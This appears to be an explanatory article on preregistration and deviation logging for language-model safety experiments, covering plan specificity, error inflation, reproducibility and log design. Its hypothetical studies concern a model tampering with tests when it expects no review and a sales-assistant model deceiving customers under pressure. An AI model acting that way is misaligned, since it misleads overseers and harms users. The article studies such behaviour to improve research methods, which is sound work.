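# Logging deviations from preregistered plans in machine-learning safety research

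## What a preregistered plan is and why departures from it matter

Preregistration means fixing a study's hypotheses, methods and analyses in a dated document before anyone knows the results it covers. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a paper on natural language processing research, describes the usual process. Researchers register their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, timestamped platform. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any divergences when they publish.

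The freeze is the moment after which researchers may add to the plan but no longer edit it. A deviation is any difference between what the frozen plan specified and what the researchers did. A deviation log is a dated record of every deviation, kept while the study runs. Readers give extra weight to a preregistered result because the researchers could not fit the method to the outcome. Each deviation makes that possible again, and the log helps readers judge to what extent.

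Records of this kind now appear in work on language models, which most current AI safety experiments study. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies, lists every exception to its plan with the date, the reason, the rule that applied and the model outputs the researchers had seen by then. (A harness is the code around a model that sends prompts, sets limits, retries failures and reads answers.) A person's exposure is what they had already seen when they made a decision, and much of the later argument about a deviation depends on it.

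### A small experiment

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether a language model cheats more when it has no reason to expect inspection. The team writes 400 programming tasks, each with automatic tests that the finished code must pass, and gives the model every task twice, once with a notice that people will review the work and once without. A second program, the grader, marks whether the model tampered with the tests instead of solving the task. In the preregistered plan, the team predicts more tampering without the notice, counts a refusal to attempt a task as "no tampering", and sets a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference if none exists.

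Only the tasks where the two runs differ provide evidence about the notice's effect. Suppose there are 36 such tasks, and the model tampered only without the notice in 24 and only with it in 12. If the notice made no difference, each task would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.065, which is too high for the prediction to pass its test.

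Someone on the team then points out that a model has no chance to tamper with a task it refuses. The team drops every task with a refusal, which removes three of the 36 and leaves a split of 23 to 10. The probability falls to 0.035, and the paper can report a significant effect.

Dropping the refusals is a deviation. The registered analysis gave 0.065, and the as-run analysis, which drops the refusals, gave 0.035. The argument for dropping them is reasonable, and the team could have written it into the plan before the freeze. But they raised it only after seeing the first result, and they would not have raised it if that result had been 0.035. This makes it an outcome-dependent choice, which is a choice about method or reporting that would have been different had the results been different.

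Many deviations are not influenced by the results. Suppose the company that hosts the model withdraws it on the second day, before anyone has looked at an answer, and the team moves to the successor model. The results cannot have guided the switch, but readers need to know that the study is now about a different model. The team records the change in an addendum, a dated entry that clarifies or changes the plan after the freeze. If the plan had already contained the instruction "if the host withdraws the model, use the next version", the team would have been following a contingency rule, not deviating from the plan.

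*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) includes an outcome-dependent choice. The paper studies what else changes when someone edits a language model to stop it refusing requests. One prediction concerned decisions that the model made with low confidence, which the plan defined as 0.45 or below. At most 0.2% of decisions in any arm of the study met that definition, so the researchers declared the prediction unconfirmed. After seeing the data, they raised the threshold to 0.60. At that threshold, the effect in Gemma, one of the two model families, was the opposite of what they had predicted. They report both results and label the new threshold exploratory. The choice was outcome-dependent because they would have had no reason to raise the threshold if enough decisions had fallen at or below 0.45. The term describes how a choice was made and does not imply wrongdoing, and in this case the new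 threshold did not help the hypothesis.

Confirmatory analysis tests a claim by rules fixed in advance, while exploratory analysis looks for claims in data the researchers have already seen. The distinction can apply within a single paper. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a study of deception in language models, contains five experiments, four of them preregistered. For the remaining one, the researchers froze the design before collecting data but settled the analysis rules after collection had begun, and they warn that its result "should not be described as preregistered confirmatory evidence". Exploratory results are still worth publishing. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that a surprising result is more credible if researchers label it exploratory and then confirm it in a preregistered follow-up than if they present it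 as something they had expected all along.

### Where the practice came from

Medicine had registries first. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries. Medicine also has the most developed rules for recording departures, set out in a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards. The council approved the first version in 1996. The current text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), whose passages on deviations took effect in July 2025.

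Under that guideline the investigator, who runs the trial at one site, "should document all protocol deviations". The investigator should also explain important deviations and, where applicable, act to prevent them from recurring. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the whole trial, sets the criteria for importance. A deviation is important if it may significantly affect the completeness, accuracy or reliability of the data, or the rights, safety or well-being of participants. Once the trial is unblinded, meaning that the people running it can learn who received which treatment, departures from the planned statistics should occur only in exceptional circumstances and with a documented justification, and the sponsor should disclose them in the trial report. The guideline's principles also include timely registration in a public database.

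Most language-model experiments have no participants to protect, so they don't need the parts of this system meant for that. The rest applies well. Researchers can record every deviation, explain the important ones, and hold changes made after seeing results to a higher standard than changes made before.

Psychology adopted preregistration later and under pressure. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated published psychology experiments. Statistically significant results had been reported in 97% of the original studies but appeared in only 36% of the replications, and the effects were about half the original size. Reformers blamed ordinary flexibility in research more than occasional fraud. Researchers could try several exclusions or outcome measures until one gave a significant result (p-hacking), or present a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if they had started with it (HARKing,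 "hypothesizing after results are known"). Preregistration constrains both practices. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This fits the idea that the reform works, though researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful to begin with. Researchers rarely turned out to follow their plans exactly. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations in psychology, holds that preregistration keeps its value as long as researchers document their departures well, which most in the field have not done.

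*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) recounts that preregistration came to machine learning in two forms. The first was the registered report, taken up by a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, one of the field's main conferences, and by a successor workshop. Reviewers assess a registered report before the experiments happen, and the venue provisionally commits to publishing the results whatever they are, while a plain preregistration gets no peer review (Gundersen, *The Case Against Registered Reports*, 2021). Writers do not always distinguish the terms, and some who argue for preregistration mean the reviewed kind. For the second, lighter form, *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) offers a template in which researchers fix the question, variables, data, transformations, metrics and baselines before they touch the test set. *Preregistering NLP Research*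 (2021) had already argued that registration adds little work in language processing, especially for projects that need ethics approval and so require a similar description anyway.

### How choice inflates error

A significance test comes with a stated risk of error, and the stated risk holds for one test chosen in advance. Suppose there is no true effect. A test at the 0.05 level then gives a false positive, an apparent effect produced by chance, with probability 0.05, and stays clear with probability 0.95. If a team runs k independent tests, the probability that all of them stay clear is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

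1 − 0.95^k

which comes to 9.75% for two tests, 22.6% for five and 40.1% for ten. A team that runs ten and reports only the one that succeeded, at "p < 0.05", has understated its risk of error by a factor of eight.

Alternative analyses of a single dataset are rarely independent, and when they aren't, the formula overstates the risk of a false positive. For two tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 5% plus 5%, minus the chance that both give one. Independent tests both give one only 0.25% of the time, so the total is 9.75%. If the tests share so much data that when one gives a false positive, the other does too half the time, then both give one 2.5% of the time and the total falls to 7.5%. If the two analyses always agree, the risk stays at 5%. In the tampering experiment, the two treatments of refusals have 33 informative tasks in common, so choosing between them inflates the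 false-positive risk by less than the formula suggests. Rewording the prompt and collecting new answers comes closer to an independent draw.

Correcting for several tests is easy when their number, k, is known; the simplest method divides the 0.05 threshold by k. Often k is unknown, because the team may not have counted its attempts and because analyses it never ran can count too. A researcher who looks at the data and then runs only one sensible analysis has still made a choice that depends on the data if different data would have led to a different analysis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths, and it can happen even when nobody is fishing for a result. A frozen plan fixes the number of possible analyses before the data can influence it. A deviation log records where the researchers left the plan, so a reader can at least see which other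 analyses became possible and what the researchers knew when they chose one.

### Three senses of reproducibility

Machine-learning researchers often respond to such worries by releasing their code. How much this helps depends on which of three checks is meant by "reproducibility".

A reader can check a published number by rerunning the released code on the saved model outputs. For the tampering experiment, this will give 0.035 every time. Generating new outputs is less certain to reproduce the number because, as Vaccaro notes, the company behind a hosted model may change the model's behaviour without changing its version name.

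Another team may repeat the study from its written plan, using their own code and newly collected answers. This shows whether the plan is complete enough to follow and whether the procedure gives a similar result again.

Someone may also test the claim on new data, with different tasks, other wordings of the notice or other models. If the claim is that models tamper more when they have no reason to expect inspection, it should still hold after changes unrelated to inspection.

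Successfully rerunning the code reveals little about the other two. The released code contains the pipeline that the team published but may omit the wordings, models, settings and exclusion rules that the team tried and abandoned. A number picked from twenty attempts can be reproduced as faithfully as a number from a single attempt. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same pipeline, from credibility, which depends on whether the result reflects a robust phenomenon or a pipeline tuned to produce it. She adds that releasing code leaves the wrong people to detect such tuning. Reviewers with deadlines and outsiders who pay for every model call will seldom try the alternatives, while the original researchers already know what they tried.

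An unlogged departure causes harm when someone repeats the study from the plan. A second team follows the frozen plan for the tampering experiment, counts refusals as "no tampering", happens to get the same answers from the model, and arrives at 0.065 instead of the published 0.035. The second team sees a failed replication and cannot tell whether chance, a change in the model or something undocumented explains it. The released code may well contain a line that removes refusals, and a patient reader might find it, but the line doesn't show when the original team added it or what they had seen by then. If the original team had logged the change, the second team would have known to run the analysis both ways.

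### Cheap reruns and many defensible settings

In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vaccaro argues that this problem is worse in experiments on AI agents, language models that act or answer as participants, than in most research. She says the risk of searching for a result depends on how much another attempt costs and how many defensible settings there are to try. Experiments on people leave plenty of room for choice, but recruiting and paying participants makes each attempt expensive. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics narrow the choices. In experiments on AI agents, trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can combine different choices of model and version, prompt wording, sampling randomness, output length limit, treatment of refusals, retry policy and rule for turning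 text into data. Researchers also tend to refine a prompt in response to the model's answers, which blurs the line between the pilot and the experiment. And there is no test set to hold back, because the experiment is the evaluation.

To show how much the settings can change a result, she ran a simulation on anchoring, the well-documented human tendency to let an initial number pull a later estimate towards it. She tested nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) under three system prompt conditions. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question, gave the model a human-like persona, mentioned incentives, or was absent. She also varied how far the anchor was from a plausible answer (three levels), how it was delivered (three methods), the estimation question (five) and whether outliers were kept or removed, which gave 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 ×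 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and a positive value means that the estimates moved towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

The anchoring indices ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, well beyond the human range. Depending on which results they selected, researchers could report human-like anchoring or none. They could even choose three models that agreed and report a consistent effect "across three model families", which would sound like a robustness check.

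Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Of the six factors, only the outlier rule concerns the analysis of existing data. The other five change the experiment, so the spread in results may partly reflect real differences. If two models anchor to different degrees, as they may, two researchers who each report on one of them are both right about their own model. The simulation therefore shows how much room there is to select results when a paper makes a general claim from a few of the possible setups. It doesn't estimate how often researchers select results this way, or the false-positive rate when they do.

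In 2023, the economist John Horton and his co-authors argued instead that low costs weaken the case for preregistration. They said it suits traditional experiments because those have high fixed costs, but when a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that expense used to limit searching, and that preregistration can now do so instead. She points to meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of published studies, which costs almost nothing. Medical researchers still came to endorse a registry for such reviews, PROSPERO, because they had so much freedom in choosing which studies and outcomes to include.

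Her reply is persuasive about the need for preregistration but less so about whether it would work, because when experiments are easy to run, it is also easy to search for a result first and register the plan afterwards. She concedes this, and her proposed template asks for a history of pilot tests, which a dishonest researcher can falsify. Horton's objection is still partly right where outsiders do rerun an experiment across many settings, since they would soon find that a selected result does not hold up. A team can also reconcile the two positions by preregistering a range of models, prompts and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. This takes advantage of how easy the experiments are to run and removes the choice of which results to report.

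### Why safety research has a stake

Vaccaro points out that experiments on AI behaviour inform policies on where people deploy these systems. A safety result may feed directly into a decision to release, restrict or hold back a model, and the people who run the experiments can prefer a particular result. A developer with a launch date has reason to hope for a reassuring one, while a researcher whose standing rests on finding dangers has reason to hope for an alarming one. In the tampering experiment, the developer could report 0.065 and no significant difference, the researcher could report 0.035 and a model that cheats when unobserved, and each could defend their treatment of refusals. A frozen plan commits both of them to a treatment chosen in advance.

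A team that would rather find no danger can usually get that result by trying several analyses, even when the danger is real. Suppose any single analysis would detect the danger 80% of the time. With two independent analyses, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8², or 36%; with five it is 67%. A false all-clear before a release may do more harm than a false alarm.

Selection also works on whole studies. If researchers publish only the experiments that show an effect, the literature as a whole misleads even if every published paper followed its plan. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry where safety researchers submit their protocols in advance, linked to a venue that publishes the results whether or not the method worked. Researchers could then see what others had tried, and automated systems might one day use thousands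 of small null results to forecast how a model will behave.

The same proposal lists many difficulties. A failed attempt is evidence only if the people who tried were competent, so someone has to review the entries, and the people best qualified to do so may have better uses for their time. Some safety work stays private. A public registry could draw attention to dangerous lines of research, and if those were left out, readers might identify them by noticing what was missing. Researchers would have to join in large numbers and write up results that bring them little credit. The author concludes that the full scheme probably isn't a good idea, and prefers more modest steps, such as small grants for writing up negative results and well-known researchers arguing publicly for publishing them.

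Interest in building such a venue remains limited. *An Alignment Journal* announced a planned peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, and a reader asked about accepting papers on the strength of their experimental design. One of the organisers replied that this was probably a low priority because the journal would open with foundational and conceptual work. The organiser expected such work to suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does, and said preregistering it would be more like preregistering numerical mathematics. That is a fair answer for theory, but it does not fit an experiment like the one on tampering, where the finding depends on three refused tasks.

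## Writing a plan that makes departures recognisable

A departure from a plan can be recognised only if the plan rules something out. The change in the tampering experiment was visible only because the plan specified how to count a refusal. If the plan had read "we will exclude invalid responses", the team could have kept the refusals or dropped them, and either result would have passed as preregistered, with an empty deviation log.

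A sentence in a plan is specific enough if a stranger with the study's files could tell whether the team kept to it. Numeric thresholds make this easier to check. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in language-model mathematics, the researchers set a numeric threshold for every confirmatory prediction. On the day they froze the plan for the Gemma model, before measuring anything, they withdrew one of those thresholds. If they had predicted only "a substantial effect", a stranger reading the files could not have seen that change.

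### What to fix

A name such as "GPT-4" covers several versions that can behave differently. For a hosted model, the plan needs the full identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview, the API version and the dates of use. For a model with public weights, it needs a hash of the checkpoint (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file does) and any quantisation (rounding of the weights to save memory). Chat apps often hide the exact version. In that case, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises recording the model family, the dates and the settings, and stating that the underlying version is unknown and may change.

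The plan should quote each prompt in full, including the system prompt, any worked examples and the order of the parts, because small changes in wording or formatting can alter the model's answers. If the plan specifies only "a prompt that raises the stakes", the team could switch between many different prompts without departing from it.

Sampling settings control how the model picks each piece of text. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, top-p cuts off unlikely continuations, and a seed fixes the random draws where the host supports one. The number of answers per prompt also matters, because a team that hasn't fixed it can keep sampling until it gets an answer it likes. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee identical output. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, 58% of one model's outputs changed when the researchers moved it to a second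 type of graphics card, although the study's verdicts stayed the same. A team that runs its own models should therefore name the hardware in its plan.

Token limits cap the length of an answer, and retry limits cap how often the harness repeats a failed request. A condition with a higher token limit may score better just because it has more room to reason. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), which compares prompts for generating code, has an unusually strict retry policy. Once generation has begun, the researchers do not regenerate any output for any reason, because replacing disappointing outputs is an easy way to bias a comparison. Under such a rule, a study can lose data when a server fails, but any second output for the same task is clearly a deviation.

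The harness also needs a fixed version, and preferably a saved copy of everything it sends. *What Does a Harness Repair?* grew out of an earlier experiment in which the calling code had sent the model the correct answer to each question, presented as the model's own previous reply. Comparing the number of tokens sent with the number in the intended request exposed the error, which repeating the experiment through the same code had not done.

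If a language model does the grading, the plan should specify its version, prompt, settings and permitted labels, as it does for the model being tested. It should also cover what happens when graders disagree or a grader refuses.

A plan needs to define refusals, empty outputs and unreadable answers, and say how each will be handled. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, recommend defining a valid output by its format and permitted labels, then stating what happens to the rest. The rule might be to rerun an invalid output once with identical settings and exclude it if it is still invalid. Excluding invalid answers from the denominator can change a result severalfold. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law. NB-Llama 8B was correct on 8.5% of all 880 questions,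 or on 27.2% of the 276 answers that the scoring program could interpret.

A planned sample size is of little use without a stopping rule. A team that tests at the 0.05 level both halfway through and at the end has about an 8.3% chance of a false positive if there is no true effect. If the plan doesn't allow an early test, running one is a visible departure.

The primary outcome is the quantity the main claim is based on, and how it is defined can determine the result. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman and colleagues describe earlier work on how far social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten reposts was right almost 100% of the time, which is easy because so few posts get that many. When the task was to predict the number of reposts from the same data, the model explained about 35% of the variation.

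The plan must name the test and its decision rule, including how to interpret a failure to reject the null hypothesis. Nicolaysen fixed three possible verdicts for the main hypothesis of a second run. A rejection of the null hypothesis counted as "supported". Without a rejection, the result was "inconclusive" if the 95% interval reached an effect of 10 percentage points, and "no effect of interest" if it didn't. Describing an inconclusive result as evidence of absence would therefore have contradicted the plan.

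### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro turns most of these points into fields on a form and adds others about the history and structure of the study. Researchers state how many prompt versions they tried in the pilot, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. A team that tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern, though it has not necessarily done anything wrong. The pilot history also helps readers interpret later log entries. If the team returns to an abandoned wording halfway through the study, readers can see that the team already knew how that wording performed.

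Researchers also label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory before they run it. If they plan to check a finding across several prompts, models or settings, they list them all and report the result for each. The form ends with commitments about sharing outputs and code, and a declaration that data collection has not begun.

Vaccaro proposes staged preregistration for decisions that have to wait for pilot data. Before the pilot starts, researchers specify the possible conditions and how they will respond to each. In her example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and take harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. She accepts that so much detail takes work and that a team may end up reporting an analysis it no longer considers the best, but she says departures remain acceptable when researchers disclose and justify them.

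Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that depends less on researchers' honesty than a declared pilot history does. Researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it, and run the confirmatory analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They cannot tune a prompt to that model in advance because it does not exist yet. Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on tasks with known answers, including detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. They looked for configurations that produced a false finding on one model, then tried the same configurations on the next release. The false finding did not recur in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for a task about food diaries.

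So roughly a quarter of the false findings survived. The protocol also can't help a team studying one particular existing model, as teams often do before a release decision. Its advice on eligibility is useful more widely. Thomas and colleagues want the criteria to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies. They ask for named model families, thresholds such as price or a minimum benchmark score, and a rule for families that do not exist yet. A criterion like "a comparable frontier model" would let the team choose which models qualify.

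### A lighter template, and six researchers using it

Hofman and colleagues wrote their template for predictive modelling, where researchers build a model by trial and error and cannot describe it fully at the outset. The template splits registration into two stages. Before training, researchers record how they define the problem and how they will measure success. After training, but before using the test set, they record the finished model and how they trained it. Keeping the test set unseen protects the final estimate, so researchers can leave the method open for longer than in Vaccaro's form.

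The second part has a field for plan adjustments, so researchers may change the plan between the two stages as long as they report the changes. The sample answer, for a model that predicts who survived the Titanic, is "I dropped two additional features (sex, age)". This would not be detailed enough for a log entry, because it omits the reason for the change and what the researcher had seen when making it.

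The template's designers then watched six doctoral students in machine learning use it. In 90-minute sessions, each student planned and built a model to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. The students had received the training data beforehand with the outcome columns shuffled, so they could study each variable on its own but not how the inputs related to the outcomes.

Several students used the preregistration form to note options and had to be reminded to commit. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem, which would have been fine if the plan had included a rule for reporting both. Another considered rescaling the survey answers to run from 1 to 5 but did not commit to it, then chose 0 to 1 during training. Because the plan had not fixed a scale, this choice could not be recognised as a departure. A third student registered a plan to replace missing values with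 the mean. The student later came to prefer the mode (the most common value) but kept the mean because of the plan.

At the end, the students said what they would do if the test result was disappointing. Three would follow the plan. The other three described steps that reused the test data, which would make the final estimate too optimistic unless they reported the reuse. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration, and all six saw obstacles, such as the time it takes and the ease of deviating unnoticed.

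Six students from one department are not enough to show that the template improves research, and the reminders probably made their plans more specific. In the sessions, plans were vague where students who understood the task thought they had made a decision but had only listed the options. Some noticed this only when they had to write the code.

### Writing contingency rules

A contingency rule has to be as specific as the rest of the plan. Almost anything the team does would comply with the rule "we may raise the token limit if answers are cut off". A more specific version is "if more than 10 of the first 40 answers, counting both arms together, reach the 1,000-token limit, we will raise it to 2,000 in both arms, discard those 40 answers and start again; we will do this once". This version has a countable trigger and a single response, and it can be used only once. It also counts both arms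 together, so the team can apply it without looking at the difference between them.

Rules that depend on the main result need extra care. "If the difference is not significant, we will double the sample and test again" is specific, and following it is not a deviation. But it gives the team two chances at significance, with the same 8.3% risk of a false positive as an early test. The plan can keep the total risk near 5% by setting a stricter threshold of about 0.029 for both tests.

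Someone also has to check whether the trigger has occurred. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, said the researchers would revise one grader's prompt if that grader's agreement with physicians fell below a kappa of 0.60. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The physicians read 100 answers, but the researchers compared their judgements with those of a different grader. Only seven of the 100 answers had scores from the grader named in the rule, so nobody knows whether the rule should have applied. Leaving a contingency rule unchecked is a deviation, and to prevent it the plan can name who will make the check, when, and on which data.

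### Sorting borderline cases

Most doubtful cases are easier to classify once someone finds the relevant sentence in the plan. If the sentence prescribes what the team did in those circumstances, the team followed a contingency rule. If the plan left the point open, an addendum that settles it is a clarification. If the plan fixed the point and the team did something else, the change is a deviation. An extra analysis that replaces nothing in the plan is a new exploratory analysis. The cases below come from *norregel*, *IatroBench* and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of training models to reply in the user's language variety.

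| What happened | Class | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot showed that two Gemma models used reasoning tokens, so Nicolaysen ran each of them three times | Contingency rule | The locked plan prescribed three runs in that case |
| The researchers in *Answering in the User's Variety* added a second set of language-feature lists before first using it | Clarification | The plan allowed for the lists in two steps |
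| They fixed bugs in the program that detects those features, before any main run | Clarification or deviation | It depends on whether the plan froze the intended behaviour or the code |
| They used 287 requests instead of 300 | Deviation | The plan fixed the number |
| Nobody made the agreement check in *IatroBench* | Deviation | The plan required the check |
| The researchers in *Answering in the User's Variety* added a paired test | New exploratory analysis | It replaced no registered test |

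The bug fixes may or may not be deviations, depending on what the plan specified. If it defined what the detector should count and the code missed some of it, the repair brought the study back to the plan, but if it froze the code itself, the repair was a deviation. The added test could be confirmatory only if an addendum had specified it before anyone saw the data it used.

The papers define deviations more broadly. *Answering in the User's Variety* lists all four of its cases as deviations, and Nicolaysen's plan required an entry in the deviation record whenever a rule was triggered. Recording too much adds a few lines, and readers can reclassify an entry they can see.

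A clarification can bias a result as much as a deviation can. If a sentence in the plan has two reasonable readings and the team picks one after seeing which gives a significant result, the choice depends on the outcome even though it doesn't contradict the plan. Every addendum, including a clarification, therefore needs a note of what its writers had already seen.

### Deciding in advance what a departure costs

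A plan can also state which departures make a claim no longer confirmatory. The fourth study of *What Does a Harness Repair?* uses the simplest rule, which is that any deviation in the record makes every result descriptive only. The researchers had promised to compute a hash of the text of every request and commit the full list before the first call of the replication stage. Instead, the harness saved each request and its hash just before sending it. The researchers disclosed this difference in an addendum before that stage but didn't classify it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, concluded in a review that it was a deviation under their rule.

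The researchers accepted the stricter reading and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same, but 5 of 12 claims lost the label marking them as having met their criteria. The researchers point out that they adopted this reading after seeing the results. It went against their own claims, which makes it easier to believe. But when a rule attaches the same penalty to every departure, a great deal depends on whether a change counts as a departure at all, and a less scrupulous team has a reason to call its changes clarifications.

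The third study in the same paper had a narrower rule, which set a minimum number of questions for a confirmatory test. Autocast, a set of forecasting questions, fell 23 short, so the researchers treated that part of the study as exploratory and left the other parts unchanged. Because the rule was based on a count, they did not have to interpret whether it applied.

A plan could combine the two approaches by grading departures and applying the penalty claim by claim:

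- A departure that changes no request, output, label or analysis goes into the log and costs nothing.
- If the team replaces an analysis but can still run the registered one on unaltered data, the registered analysis remains confirmatory and the replacement is exploratory.
- If someone who has seen graded answers changes the prompts, the grading or the exclusions, every claim that relies on the change becomes exploratory.

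Under this scheme, the missing list of hashes would have carried no penalty. Grading reintroduces some judgement, because someone has to decide whether a departure changed anything. Where possible, the plan should let them decide by comparing files, as the researchers did when they reran their analysis.

### Trying out the plan

An author can easily overlook gaps that stop anyone else from running the plan. Each question in *norregel* asks for the value in force on a given date, and a program compares the answer with the values the law has contained over time. Nicolaysen locked the set of questions and answers four times, reopening it after each of the first three locks because checks found errors, including 24 questions about dates before the value applied. Language-model agents under Nicolaysen's direction then audited the fourth locked version and found a question with a wrong answer key,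 an exclusion rule that existed only as a recommendation, hypotheses that nobody could test without asking the author, and answer formats that the scoring program could not read.

Each of these problems would probably have forced a decision later, when the team might already have seen results. If the answer key is wrong, the team must choose between following the plan and scoring the answer correctly. If a hypothesis needs its author to explain it, the author can give an explanation that fits the data.

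Before any model ran, Nicolaysen published an addendum with a new scoring program, exact definitions of the question sets and tests, and reference code for the analysis. The program handled all 49 awkward answer formats from the audit and 800 synthetic answers as expected. In a dry run that used the correct answers as the model's replies, it marked all 916 main questions correct. The addendum left some points unsettled, such as what to do after an interrupted run, which of two meanings of "primary set" applied, and whether the text or the code took precedence when they disagreed. A separate protocol settled several of these before the runs. A check of 37 questions in the main analysis found no wrong answer keys, but that result is compatible with wrong keys for up to 9.5% of the remaining questions, or about 80.

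The real answers then included formats that the synthetic ones had not, because testers can only invent formats they have thought of. The scoring program could not interpret 68.6% of NB-Llama's answers. A language model read 30 of these in full and found that nine contained one clear value in a format the program did not accept. Nicolaysen wrote a more tolerant program and labelled its results exploratory. With this program, NB-Llama's share of correct answers rose from 8.5% to 11.5%. There had already been a warning sign in the pilot, where 14 of NB-Llama's 20 answers were uninterpretable. A contingency rule could have required someone to read such answers and fix the program before the main run.

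### A plan for a worked example

Later sections use an invented study of deception. A language model acts as a sales assistant. Each scenario contains a fact about a product and a customer's question about it, and an honest answer would make a sale less likely. The team writes 400 scenarios and assigns them at random to two arms of 200. In the pressure arm, the system prompt includes a sales target. In the neutral arm, it doesn't. The frozen plan contains these entries:

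| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Model | One open-weight model, with its checkpoint hash and no quantisation |
| Prompts | Both system prompts and all 400 scenarios, verbatim |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, one answer per scenario |
| Limits | At most 1,000 tokens; up to three retries if a request fails, none if the model returns an answer |
| Harness | One version of the code, with its hash |
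| Grader | A second model, with its version and prompt, labels each answer "deceptive" or "not deceptive" |
| Refusals | The grader labels them "not deceptive" |
| Empty outputs | The team excludes any output that contains no text apart from spaces and line breaks |
| Stopping | The team stops after all 400 scenarios and runs no test before then |
| Primary outcome | The share of non-empty answers labelled "deceptive" in each arm |
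| Test | Two-sided two-proportion z-test |
| Decision | A p-value below 0.05 supports a difference between the arms |

The test compares the observed difference with the variation that chance would produce if both arms had the same true rate. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of deceptive answers, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of non-empty answers, and p the share of deceptive answers in both arms together, then

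z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

and the result is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With no empty outputs and 40 deceptive answers in the neutral arm, the pressure arm would need at least 57, or at most 25. If the true rates were 20% and 30%, a study of this size would detect the difference about 64% of the time. Each empty output reduces n₁ or n₂ by one, so the definition of "empty" can affect the verdict when the result is close to the threshold.

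## Keeping an append-only log and proving when entries were made

In the invented study of the sales assistant, the plan excludes empty answers. Suppose that 18 of the 400 answers are empty, 4 in the pressure arm and 14 in the neutral arm, and that the grader labels 57 answers "deceptive" in the pressure arm and 40 in the neutral arm. In the registered analysis, the team compares 57 out of 196 with 40 out of 186 and gets a p-value of 0.089. The analyst then points out that an empty answer isn't deceptive, and that the plan already counts refusals as "not deceptive". If the team keeps the empty answers and counts them the same way, it compares 57 out of 200 with 40 out of 200, and the p-value falls to 0.047.

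The team makes the change and records it as the third entry in its deviation log:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 3 |
| Time | Decided on 14 May 2026 at 15:10 UTC, written at 15:25 UTC |
| Plan clause | "Empty outputs" |
| Planned | Exclude any output that contains no text apart from spaces and line breaks |
| Done | Kept all 18 empty outputs and counted them as "not deceptive" |
| Reason | An empty answer does not mislead the customer, and the plan treats refusals this way |
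| Exposure | The analyst and the lead researcher had seen every label, the rates in both arms and the registered result (p = 0.089). The analyst had also run the new analysis |
| Decided by | The lead researcher, on the analyst's proposal |
| Expected effect | Already known: the difference grows from 7.6 to 8.5 percentage points, p falls to 0.047, and the verdict changes |
| Links | Hash of the file of outputs; both versions of the analysis script; both sets of results |

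The identifier lets the paper and later entries refer to this one, and consecutive numbering makes a missing entry easy to notice. The entry has two times because people often write down a decision some time after making it. Quoting the clause saves the reader from searching for it in the plan. In the benchmark of Norwegian law, Nicolaysen similarly uses a table to give the source file and line for every deviation.

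A team should fill in the expected effect before it runs the new analysis, if it can. The entry then shows whether the team knew which way the change would push the result. Here the analyst had already found this out, so the team has to say so.

The "decided by" field may need to include software. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026), a Claude model was the lead analyst, while the human author approved the rules, committed files and launched runs. Separate copies of the model, which shared no memory with the first, then audited its work. If a model proposes a change, its exposure is whatever the team had put in its context, and the person who approves the change may have seen much less.

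Links are only useful if the files still exist. *Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested whether long instructions describing a profession help a language model with scientific problems. In one part of the study, the harness killed and restarted 19 stuck jobs. Kassis reports the restarts and checks what happens if all 19 jobs score zero, but the results of the interrupted attempts are gone, so nobody can now see how far they had got.

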